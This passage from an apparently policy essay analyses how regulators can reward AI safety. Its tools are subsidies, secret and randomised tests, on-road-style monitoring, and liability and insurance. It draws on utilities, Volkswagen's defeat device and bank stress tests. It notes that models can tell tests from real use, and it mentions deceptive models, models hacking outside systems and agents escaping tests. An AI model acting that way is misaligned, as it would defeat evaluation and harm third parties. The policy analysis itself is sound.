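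In July 2025, the Independent Water Commission, chaired by Jon Cunliffe, criticised Ofwat for relying too heavily on statistical comparisons between companies. It recommended a new regulator that would supervise each company individually and intervene earlier. It also wanted much better information about the condition of pipes and treatment works, where neglect can take years to affect performance figures.

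The UK government immediately announced that it would abolish Ofwat. Its white paper of January 2026 adopted the supervisory approach, with dedicated teams for individual companies and regular checks on infrastructure. These plans are not yet evidence that judgment works better than formulas, because the new regulator needs time to build expertise and the results of better maintenance will appear slowly.

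### Paying for AI safety at cost

As in cost-of-service regulation, a government could pay AI developers for safety work based on its cost rather than its effect on a score. This could fund internal security and long-term research, which alignment tests don't measure. In the earlier two-task example, where unmeasured work was worth twice as much as measured work, the best reward for the score was zero and the combined gain was 2.67. If accountants could verify the amount of unmeasured work, paying 0.5 for each unit would raise the gain to 3.5.

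The payment could be a subsidy that covers part of a developer's safety spending, or a tax credit that deducts part of it from the developer's tax bill. A tax credit is worth little to a company without taxable profits unless the government pays out the unused credit in cash. The law could also require developers to spend a certain amount of their own money on safety.

Suppose a developer already spends $100 million a year on safety, and a 50% subsidy leads it to spend $20 million more. The government pays $60 million, or $3 for each extra dollar of safety work. If it subsidised only spending above the original $100 million, it would pay $10 million for the same increase. But developers that expected such a rule could cut their spending beforehand to get a lower baseline.

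Padding and relabelling would waste some of the money. A developer pads when it spends more than the work requires, such as $15 million on a project that could cost $10 million. Full reimbursement would cover the extra $5 million, but a 50% subsidy would leave the developer to pay $2.5 million of it, which discourages padding. A developer relabels when it reports ordinary work as safety work. If it describes $40 million of planned product testing as safety research, a 50% subsidy gives it $20 million for doing nothing new. A lower subsidy rate reduces this gain but never turns it into a loss, so the regulator needs audits and penalties for false claims.

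A spending requirement has the same weakness. If a developer with a $2 billion research budget must spend 10% of it on safety and now spends $120 million, it can comply by relabelling $80 million of its other research as safety work. The rule also penalises a developer that finds a cheaper way to do the same safety work, because the developer has to spend the savings on something else that qualifies.

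Safety work is harder to define in AI than in tree trimming. Training a model to follow instructions reliably may reduce risk, but it also makes the product more valuable, so a developer could honestly classify it as safety work or as product development. A narrow list of eligible work, such as securing model weights, is easier to audit but leaves out research that nobody anticipated. Cost-based support would also favour work with documented expenses. A company can claim for researchers' salaries and computing time, but the main cost of postponing a launch is lost revenue, which an auditor can only estimate. Like the utilities that profit from equipment but not from tree trimming, developers might buy more of what the scheme covers and neglect cheaper precautions.

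### Where the comparison with utilities breaks down

AI developers set their own prices, compete with one another and keep whatever they save, so they already have the strong incentive to cut costs that a price cap gives a utility. Because their prices aren't regulated, a regulator can't weaken that incentive by changing a pricing rule. It can only pay part of the cost of safety work, which requires separating that cost from the company's other spending. If a government reimbursed nearly all of a developer's costs, as a utility regulator can for a utility, it would also be paying for the capability work that competes with safety.

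Competition gives developers a reason to maintain the quality that customers can see. Brown and Sappington (2023) note that intense competition can compel suppliers to provide high-quality services at prices that reflect their costs. Customers can try several AI models and leave one that ignores instructions, so following instructions resembles a search good. They may discover occasional deception only after months of use, as with an experience good. Most will never learn whether a developer protected its model weights properly, and a stolen model could harm many people who are not customers.

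Power cuts are also frequent and visible to customers, and a regulator can count them every year, compare distributors and adjust its penalties. Catastrophic AI risks have no comparable annual count. The electricity evidence is therefore most relevant to common AI failures that outsiders can observe. For rare failures, the water industry's uninspected pipes are a closer parallel.

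## Secret and randomized tests

An electricity company under a quality scheme knows exactly which failures its regulator counts. If a regulator hides what a test will cover, AI developers can't prepare as narrowly, just as a student who doesn't know the exam questions has to study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service exams in 1830, as a way of "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part".

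In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) cite Bentham and more recent cases. For example, U.S. News published the weights in its law school ranking, and some schools then cut their full-time student numbers to raise median test scores. After English hospitals gamed a published list of targets, Bevan and Hood proposed assessing them less predictably.

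### How random weights balance effort

Ederer and colleagues add private information to the two-task model by assuming that only the agent knows which task it finds easier. One AI developer might find honesty easy to improve and resistance to attack hard, while another finds the reverse. The regulator can't tell them apart, and it wants both tasks done because the task done less well limits public safety.

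A developer does t1 units of work on its cheaper task and t2 on the other, which costs λ times as much per unit, and its total cost is ½(t1 + λ·t2)². If the regulator pays the same published rate on both tests, each developer does only its cheaper task. Suppose honesty is cheaper for one developer and attack resistance is cheaper for another. By the equal-compensation principle, the regulator can get the first developer to do both tasks only by paying it exactly λ times as much for attack resistance as for honesty. But the second developer would choose that contract too, and work only on attack resistance. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear rewards can get both developers to do both tasks.

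Now suppose the regulator tosses a coin after the work is finished and pays a per unit for one task and nothing for the other. A developer that did only its cheaper task would be gambling on the toss. If it dislikes risk, it can insure itself by doing some of each task. It lets the gap between them grow only until a dollar after an unlucky toss is worth λ times as much to it as a dollar after a lucky one. This gives two conditions:

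t1 + λ·t2 = a/(1 + λ)

r·a·(t1 − t2) = ln λ

As before, r measures the developer's dislike of risk. The table uses a = 9 and λ = 1.25.

| Dislike of risk r | Cheaper task t1 | Costlier task t2 | Difference in pay between the two tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 0 | 40.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.16 | 0.68 | 22.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 1.67 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 0.2 |

The gamble does little harm to a very risk-averse developer, because the developer insures itself almost completely. But because the regulator bases payment on only one test, errors in the two scores can't average out. In the paper's general version, the regulator can reduce the gamble by also paying for the other task at a lower rate.

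If the regulator cares enough about balance between the two tasks, random weights work better than any published linear reward when the tasks are nearly equally hard for the agent, when the agent is very risk-averse and the scores contain little error, or when the errors are very small or closely correlated.

Secret and randomized tests do worse than published rates if the regulator already knows which task takes the agent less effort, since it can then set those rates correctly. They also do worse if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the difference in effort outweighs the public's interest in balance. They generally do worse if the tasks take exactly the same effort, because an agent paid equally for both is then willing to balance them on request.

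These comparisons leave out more complicated published rules, which Ederer and colleagues acknowledge could do better. The minimum rule described earlier is fairly simple and would make both developers do both tasks. Secrecy is therefore more useful when the regulator can't afford to run every test.

### Whether a large AI developer is risk-averse enough

In the example, a developer that does both tasks accepts a difference in pay of ln λ / r between the two outcomes of the toss. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a relative risk aversion of 2, a value economists often assume for households. Then r is 2 divided by $500 billion, and the company would accept a difference of about $56 billion. Permission to release a model, if worth $500 million as in the earlier pass-mark example, is far below that, so the company would do only the cheaper task. A start-up worth $1 billion would accept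 a difference of only $112 million, so the same $500 million gamble could change its behaviour.

Executives may be more cautious than shareholders, because they could lose their jobs if the regulator refuses a launch. Secrecy costs the regulator little, since it doesn't have to pay developers for bearing the risk, but it is expensive for developers, and small developers may leave the market.

A risk-neutral developer treats the coin toss the same as a published reward of a/2 for each task. A different reward structure may still lead it to balance its work. Suppose officials draw 5 of 20 possible tests, and a developer must pass all five to get permission worth $500 million. If it is ready for 19 tests, it has a 75% chance of passing, so preparing for the last one is worth $125 million. If it is ready for only 10, its chance is 1.6%, and preparing for one more is worth about $7 million. The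 developer will therefore tend to prepare for nearly all the tests or give up on that market.

### When to announce what a test will cover

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams with speed traps. If police can watch only a few stretches of road, announcing the locations stops speeding only there. Keeping them secret may stop speeding everywhere, but if the chance of being caught is too low, drivers will speed everywhere. Lazear concludes that schools should announce exactly what they will test when students find learning difficult, and be less specific with more able students.

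A regulator that can test only 5 of 20 areas of AI safety faces the same choice. Suppose a developer pays a $40 million penalty for each tested area it has neglected.

| What the regulator announces | Areas covered if each costs $6m | Areas covered if each costs $15m |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 areas it will test | 5 | 5 |
| Only that it will draw 5 of the 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A shortlist of 13, from which it will draw 5 | 13 | 13 |

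With a fully secret draw, neglecting an area brings an expected penalty of $10 million, which is enough to make cheap work worthwhile but not expensive work. A shortlist of 13 raises the expected penalty to $15.4 million, so the developer covers all 13 at either cost. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) similarly finds that police trying to minimise crime may do best with irregular periods of intense surveillance. A regulator could pick a new shortlist at random each year, though developers might neglect long-term research in areas left off it.

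The regulator could instead double the penalty, which would make the fully secret draw effective at both costs. So the choice also depends on how large a penalty the law allows. These results don't require the developer to be risk-averse, because each area has its own cost and expected penalty.

### A game with unknown tasks

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator knows every task that matters. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. An evaluator wants an AI model to do well across all the tasks that matter to society, but it has tests for only some of them, and the developer may know of others. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tests, the developer picks a model solely to maximize its expected score, and the evaluator then runs the tests.

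If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests that omits some tasks, there is always a possible situation in which the developer's best choice is not the best for society. Truong and colleagues prove this by adding an untested task at which a different model excels and making it important enough to outweigh the rest. But the loss may be small if the work that raises the tested scores also improves the omitted tasks, as happened with Anthropic's advice conversations.

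Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a set it keeps secret. The developer maximises its expected score, weighting each task by how likely it thinks the evaluator is to draw it. It may therefore work on a task that the evaluator has never heard of, if it believes that the evaluator might have a test for it. The loss to society is at most:

4B·TV(μ, π)

Here μ is how much each task matters to society, π is how likely the developer thinks each task is to be drawn, and B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π. If four tasks matter equally and the developer thinks their chances of being drawn are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, TV is 0.2 and the bound is 0.8B.

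The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is uninformative once TV reaches 25%. A more careful proof halves the bound to 2B·TV. Under the developer's own beliefs, its model scores at least as well as the socially best one, so any loss must come from errors in those beliefs. These errors add up to 2·TV, and each is multiplied by a score difference of at most B.

Society's gain here is a weighted average, so a regulator would still need separate gates for vital safeguards.

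Each test also reveals something about the evaluator's choices. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters and updates them after each round. After the developer has seen m of the |F| possible tasks, the loss is at most 4B·m/(m + |F|). The table shows this bound and half of it for 100 possible tasks, with 5 revealed per round.

| Round | Tasks seen | Published bound | Halved bound |
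|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.19B | 0.10B |
| 6 | 30 | 0.92B | 0.46B |
| 7 | 35 | 1.04B | 0.52B |
| 20 | 100 | 2B | B |

The published bound gives no guarantee from round 7 onward, and the halved bound gives none from round 20 onward. Both are upper limits on the loss, so the actual loss may be much smaller. Leaks do harm only to the extent that the evaluator's tests are a biased sample of what matters. If the tests matched society's priorities, a developer that learned the tests would be learning those priorities.

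Truong and colleagues therefore propose that the evaluator keep correcting its selection. In each round, it finds a neglected area and moves a share ρ of its testing to tasks like the ones it missed. Incident reports and audits could reveal these gaps, and larger gaps are more likely to be found. If ρ is 0.1, only 12% of the original bias remains after 20 rounds, though the corrections add some errors. The developer's knowledge also goes out of date. With 5 tasks revealed per round, the developer never has current information worth more than about 50 tasks, which keeps the halved bound at 0.67B. If ρ is 0.2, the limit is 25 tasks and the bound is 0.4B.

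To illustrate the theory, the researchers used the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They used a statistical model to reduce the questions to eight underlying skills, then simulated a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of these tasks, which covered four of the skills. The researchers also simulated the developers rather than training AI models, and each developer divided a fixed capacity among the eight skills.

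However many fixed tests the evaluator published, the developer neglected the skills that the evaluator didn't know about. With a random test, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society. Over 200 rounds, the total loss ranged from below 0.09 to above 7.8, depending on how many tasks the evaluator revealed and how fast it corrected its selection. The loss was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected its selection slowly.

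Revealing fewer tasks makes scores noisier, so the paper offers a formula for the best number to reveal per round. The formula gives about 10 tasks when ρ is 0.01 and 12 when ρ is 0.1. In the simulation, the best numbers were 3 and 34 respectively, although a wide range worked almost equally well at the faster correction rate. Real evaluators may struggle to correct their tests even at the slower rate. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

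### Volkswagen and on-road testing

For years, regulators tested car emissions in laboratories, using a published sequence of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected the test from signs such as steering-wheel position. The software turned the emissions controls fully on in the laboratory and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

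Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The agency then told carmakers that it would add tests without disclosing what they were. From September 2017, the European Union required new car models to pass an on-road test as well as the laboratory one. The published rules for the road test limit the route and the temperature, but traffic, weather and driving style vary from trip to trip.

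Changing the order of speeds in the laboratory would have made the test less predictable, but the software could still have detected that the wheels were turning while the steering wheel stayed still. Drawing questions at random likewise doesn't help much if an AI model can distinguish a test from real use, as many can. A closer equivalent of the on-road test would measure how a model behaves in samples of its actual work, with safeguards for users' privacy.

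### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, estimates each year how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The result helps set how much capital each bank is legally required to hold. The Fed used to publish its scenarios shortly before each test but kept the details of its models confidential. It argued that banks with full details could improve their results without reducing their risks, and that they might all come to hold the same assets.

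Confidentiality didn't make the results very unpredictable. Glasserman and Tangirala found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. A bank could therefore learn a lot from its own past results, much as a developer does in the repeated game.

In December 2024, the Fed announced that it would revise its stress tests, and banking groups sued it for more transparency and a say in the rules. On 30 September 2026, the Fed adopted changes that it says make the test more transparent and publicly accountable, and capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years.

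A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026), gives arguments for and against the Fed's changes to its stress tests. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the changes would assure the public that capital requirements reflect banks' actual risks. Banking groups said the changes would make the tests more accurate and help banks plan. Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken both the tests and the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, wanted the Fed to stop using the tests to set capital requirements and instead use them to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

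The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly movement in capital requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level. Averaging alone would halve the typical yearly change if each year's result were independent of the last. A regulator could therefore use averaging to reduce volatility without disclosing its models, since averaging and disclosure address different complaints. The Fed's averaging can begin only in 2028, after the public has had a chance to comment on the models.

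Test scores won't easily show who is right. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that in June 2026, before the changes, banks' total capital fell less in the test than in any year since a 2020 reform. This could be because the banks were safer, the scenario was milder, or the banks had learned the test. Better evidence would come from checking whether banks shift towards assets that the published models treat as safe, and whether those assets then lose more than the models predict.

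### Fair notice

A company can reasonably object to losing a product for failing a test the company had never seen. Laws are supposed to tell people what they must do, and a secret test also makes it easier for officials to favour one company or hide a mistake. But the law often tolerates some vagueness. Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that vague standards can reduce gaming of tax rules and encourage companies to honour the spirit of a contract.

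A regulator can publish the standard and keep only the questions secret. It could announce that a model must not deceive users about work the model has done, list the kinds of settings the test may cover, and explain how answers are scored. A developer would then know its duty without knowing which situations the test will include. The banks had a stronger complaint than such a developer would, because the Fed withheld details of how it calculated their losses.

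Officials can also make a secret draw checkable. Before testing, they could deposit a sealed copy of all the questions with a court or an independent auditor, then use a public lottery to choose among them. Once the developer has submitted the final version of its model, they could release the questions and answers so that the developer can appeal. It would then be too late to tailor that model to the questions, but the regulator would need new questions for the next model. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests can reduce public accountability. Releasing the questions and answers afterwards restores some of it.

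### Leaks and blind spots

Secret tests also leak through staff, contractors and ordinary use. If officials test a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record every question. Suppose the regulator has 2,000 questions and draws 100 at random for each release. A developer with four releases would see about 19% of them. Ten such developers who pooled their records would have about 87%. The regulator could run the models on its own computers instead, but developers would then have to trust it with their model weights.

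Selecting tests at random does not help find a failure that neither the regulator nor the developer has imagined. If only the developer has thought of it, the possibility of a test may still encourage work on it, but this incentive weakens as releases pass without one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the regulator has a test for a certain fault, and that the regulator would use such a test in a quarter of releases. After eight releases without the test, the developer should put the chance that it exists at only 9%. Truong and colleagues' correction mechanism would help if the evaluator learned of the fault from an incident or a whistleblower, but for a catastrophic fault that could be too late.

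The regulator also can't use secret questions to reward work that doesn't affect a model's answers, such as securing its weights. To reward that work, it would have to randomise its inspections of the company too, by arriving unannounced to check who has access to the weights or choosing past launch decisions at random for review.

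## Liability for harm as an alternative to scores

Legal liability can reward safety work that tests miss, such as securing a model's weights. If a company has to pay for the harm its models cause, any precaution that makes harm less likely reduces the damages it can expect to pay, even if nobody can measure the precaution.

Tort law lets people sue for injuries even if they had no contract with whoever injured them. Its usual rule for accidents is negligence, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were.

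### Why strict liability rewards every precaution

Let a developer spend x1 on precautions that official tests detect and x2 on precautions that they don't. An accident has probability p(x1, x2) and does harm H. The total cost to society is:

x1 + x2 + p(x1, x2)·H

This total cost is lowest when the last dollar spent on each precaution prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm. Under strict liability the developer pays all three terms, so the spending that minimizes its own costs also minimizes society's. Because the measure is harm itself, there is no distortion in the earlier sense, and the angle between what the rule rewards and what the public values is zero. The regulator doesn't need to know which precautions exist.

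Suppose an accident would cause $2 billion in harm, and a $5 million security project would cut its probability from 3% to 2.5%. The project would save the developer $10 million in expected damages, although it would not raise any score.

Strict liability also gives a company a reason to delay a risky launch. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains that under negligence, an injurer who meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so has no reason to do less of a risky activity. Under strict liability, a developer pays for those accidents too, so it would postpone a launch if the delay cost it $40 million in profit but prevented $60 million of harm.

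The rule can also discourage releases that would benefit society overall, because it charges a company for harm without paying it for benefits to others. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million, give other people $300 million of benefits they don't pay for, and cause $150 million of expected harm. Releasing it would be worth $250 million to society, but the developer would lose $50 million. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence partly because negligence takes more account of such benefits.

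### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each approach costs to run.

Developers understand their AI models better than officials do, which mostly favours liability over regulation. Liability also often costs less to administer, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check everyone. The saving is smaller for AI, because there are few leading developers to check and lawsuits need expensive experts. Regulation is the better choice when the harm is so large that the developer may be unable to pay for it, or so hard to trace that the developer may never be sued.

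Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model that could cause $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that lowers the probability of that harm by 0.1 percentage points prevents $1 billion of expected harm. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected losses by $50 million, or 5% of the social benefit. It would refuse to spend $60 million on the precaution. Raising the damages wouldn't help, because the developer couldn't pay them. A developer worth $500 billion would gain 50% of the benefit. Liability is therefore weakest for small companies and for risky projects that a large company places in a thinly funded subsidiary.

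A developer's limited assets also change its mix of safety work. Suppose that in the earlier two-task example, task 1 prevents ordinary harms, which the developer can pay for in full, and task 2 prevents catastrophes. The tasks compete for the developer's effort, and it has its own reasons to do some of both.

| Rule | Work on ordinary harms | Work on catastrophes | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
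| No liability | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Liability, with 5% of catastrophic harm payable | 1.97 | 0.07 | 2.07 |
| Liability, with all harm payable | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

The table assumes that both kinds of work are equally valuable. If work on catastrophes were worth twice as much, liability with limited assets would lower the gain from 2.67 to 2.26. Like a distorted score, it would misdirect effort towards harms that victims can trace and companies can afford to compensate. The loss would be smaller if the same work prevented both kinds of harm, as good security might.

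### Harms that never reach a court

A fraud victim may not know which AI model wrote the message that deceived them, and so may not know which developer to sue. If developers pay for only one harm in five, a court that knew this ratio could restore their incentive to prevent harm by charging five times the damage. Some harms are too indirect for any lawsuit. In *The limits of liability* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of election interference and a developer whose published methods help rivals catch up, which leads everyone to hurry.

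Liability also gives developers too little incentive to fund research that other companies can use. Suppose a $30 million study would cut a developer's own expected damages by $20 million and those of four rivals by $20 million each. The study would reduce expected damages by $100 million in total, but the developer would lose $10 million by funding it. Weil suggests prizes or subsidies for such work, and Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes putting part of any punitive damages into a safety fund.

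Delay also weakens the incentive. At a discount rate of 10%, a $1 billion payment due in 15 years costs a company $239 million today, and less if it might be bankrupt by then. Legal deadlines can also expire before anyone discovers the injury, so a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would give victims six years from discovery to sue. The bill would also allow class actions, which help when many people each lose too little to justify suing alone. No legal reform can help if the harm destroys the courts or leaves nobody to sue.

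### How scores return through negligence and legal defences

Under negligence, a court has to decide what a careful developer would have done. Weil argues in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that victims will struggle to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and that current US law doesn't treat not building the system as such a precaution. Judges and juries can't observe how hard a company tried, so they will look for records. Test scores would be convenient evidence, as would a safety protocol like the one in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, which covers risk thresholds, mitigations and the use of outside assessors.

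Under negligence, reasonable care can then work like a pass mark. Suppose a developer's models cause $200 million of expected harm a year, and courts treat a $30 million testing programme as reasonable care. The programme cuts the expected harm to $150 million, and the company pays for none of what remains. A $20 million security project that courts can't assess would prevent another $80 million of harm. After its cost, the project would save the company $60 million under strict liability but lose it $20 million under negligence.

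Ramakrishnan proposes a change that would reduce this dependence on records. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. But Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because what they find could be used against them. Looking for unknown faults is already hard to reward with a score, and liability might penalise it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), by contrast, argues from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that good documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible companies. Both could be right, because records can protect a company or incriminate it, depending on whether it acted on the warnings they contain.

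A compliance defence protects companies that did what the regulator required. If passing an official test removed $400 million of expected damages, a developer would gain $400 million by passing and, again, nothing from precautions outside the test. Developers still have a fair argument for some protection, because a jury that has seen a disaster may judge a sensible decision harshly, and companies can plan better if they know their duties in advance.

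The defence can also depend on something other than a score. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis that would give developers conditional protection from liability in return for transparency about training and model specifications. This would reward disclosure, but a company that had disclosed enough could have less incentive to prevent harm. A milder rule would let victims use a failed test as evidence of negligence without making a pass a complete defence. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise thinks liability with no blanket safe harbour would give force to a developer's other duties, but says lawmakers still have to turn the principle into a workable standard.

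### Punitive damages for near misses

Because a company may not have enough assets to pay for a catastrophe, Weil proposes charging it before one happens. Courts would add punitive damages to compensation when a model caused a smaller harm that revealed a risk too large to insure.

Suppose a release has a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but a developer worth $50 billion would expect to pay only $5 million of it. If the same release has a 1% chance of a near miss, punitive damages of $9.5 billion, which the developer could afford, would add the missing $95 million to its expected payment. If the chance of a near miss were only 0.1%, the damages would have to be $95 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. Weil accepts that the method fails for dangers that give little warning.

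Some dangers do show warning signs before a catastrophe. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports, for example, that companies have disclosed several cases in which their leading models hacked outside systems. But large penalties would also give developers a reason to hide such incidents, or to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. If each near miss did $50 million of damage, halving their frequency would save the developer about $48 million in expected payments but spare the public only $250,000 in ordinary harm.

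Weil calls this a potential Goodhart problem and proposes charging punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. That would help, but someone, probably a jury hearing rival experts, would have to estimate how closely the two were connected. US law would also have to change, because punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for using them to charge a company for a disaster that didn't happen. Weil therefore thinks legislation is more likely to succeed than court decisions.

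### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Legislators could also require developers to carry liability insurance. In Weil's scheme, the required coverage would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, as predicted before training and measured before deployment. An insurer would then have to accept the risk, which would restrain a company with reckless managers.

However, the insurer faces the same problem as the regulator. Suppose a developer's expected damages are $100 million, and a $10 million security project would cut them by $30 million. If insurance covers all the damages and the premium depends only on test scores, which the project doesn't improve, the project saves the developer nothing. If the developer has to bear 40% of any loss, the project saves it $12 million and is worth doing. At 20%, the project saves it only $6 million, which is less than the project costs.

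Insurers have a better reason than most officials to distrust a bad measure, because they lose money when it misleads them. But they can lose no more than the policy limit, and they can't learn much about rare catastrophes from past claims. If the amount of cover a developer must buy rises with measured capability, the developer also benefits when its model does badly on the test, as it would under a limit on capability growth.

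The US nuclear industry has operated under such an arrangement since Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957. The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to about $166 million for each of their reactors. With some 95 reactors contributing, the two layers provide just over $16 billion. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The companies owe nothing above that limit, but Congress has promised to consider what else to do.

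The Price-Anderson Act makes far more money available to victims than one operator could provide, but it weakens that operator's own incentive to prevent accidents. After an accident at its only reactor, an operator would contribute about 1% of the total, the same as the operator of a single safe reactor elsewhere. It would also lose its power station, which is a strong reason to be careful apart from liability. The second layer, which operators share, charges them per reactor regardless of safety scores, so they gain nothing there by gaming the scores, and each has a reason to care about the others' conduct. Insurers in the first layer still rely on inspections. They paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the industry has never used the second layer.

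A similar pool in AI would cover much less of the potential loss. Five developers contributing up to $10 billion each would raise at most $50 billion, or 5% of a $1 trillion loss. If one of them released a model with a 0.01% chance of causing that loss, each rival's expected payment would rise by $1 million, which is hardly enough to make a company inspect its competitors.

### Combining liability with regulation

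Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation alone achieves the right level of care, because companies expect to escape part of the damages and the regulator doesn't know each company's risk. Using both is generally better.

Suppose a developer that spends x million dollars on precautions causes expected harm of 100/x million dollars if its models are low-risk and 900/x million dollars if they are high-risk. Half of developers are of each type, and only the developer knows which type it is. Each expects to pay for half the harm it causes.

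| Policy | Low-risk developer spends | High-risk developer spends | Average cost, including harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $7.1m | $21.2m | $42.4m |
| Best single standard alone | $22.4m | $22.4m | $44.7m |
| Standard of $10m plus liability | $10m | $21.2m | $41.8m |
| Ideal | $10m | $30m | $40m |

The standard makes low-risk developers do enough, while liability makes high-risk developers do more than the minimum. If developers expected to pay for only a quarter of the harm, the best policy would be the strict standard of $22.4 million, and liability would add nothing.

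Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) show in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that companies may take too little care under a negligence rule when they can't predict how a court will judge them, and that a regulatory minimum can correct this. The best minimum is lower when companies also face liability than when regulation is used alone. For AI, this supports requiring modest tests while keeping companies liable for harm the tests miss.

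Scores and liability complement each other best for ordinary harms. A rare catastrophe may be hard to test for and too large for the developer to pay for, so a regulator that used both policies would still reward little of the work that prevents it.

### AI liability in late 2026

The draft SAFE AI Act would combine government testing and safety standards with developer liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this liability regime ambitious. It would cover an AI agent that escaped a test and hacked another company. Liability would reward developers for better control over autonomous models, including unreleased ones, whether or not a test detected the improvement. It seems not to cover harm that a model does on a criminal's instructions, because the user intended the action. Its strength would also depend on whether victims had to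 prove carelessness and how much a developer could pay. The civil penalties that the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes punish violations rather than compensate for harm.

Other proposals in Congress differ over who should pay and when:

- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley said beforehand that developers would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, a harder standard for victims to meet than negligence.
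- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems, including for defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If the developer were insolvent, the company that deployed the system might have to pay instead, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. That gives deployers a reason to choose careful suppliers.

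Until Congress acts, victims depend mainly on existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better than new rules. But Eastland also reports that few precedents settle who pays for a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be. Companies that can't predict their liability will struggle to judge how much they should spend on safety. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that tort law can adapt to AI, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

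The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. They do have to show a defect, but courts can presume one if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements, so regulatory tests may matter under liability law too. But the European Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive, which, according to the website AI Standard of Care, would have let courts order disclosure and presume causation in some cases.

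Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, considers the AI Act sufficient, while several members of the European Parliament think recent incidents have exposed gaps in it. CEPA, a policy institute, warns that separate national rules could mean high costs for companies and little redress for many victims.

Some critics want less liability for developers. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, published by From the New World, argues that lawmakers should separate users' liability from researchers' and protect language model developers, because people can judge the risks of a specific application more sensibly than those of a general technology. This makes sense for precautions that only the user can take. But a user can't secure the developer's servers or retrain a deceptive model, and a small business that deploys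 a model could pay for even less of the damage from a catastrophe than the model's developer could.

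## Whether outside incentives weaken a developer's own motive for safety

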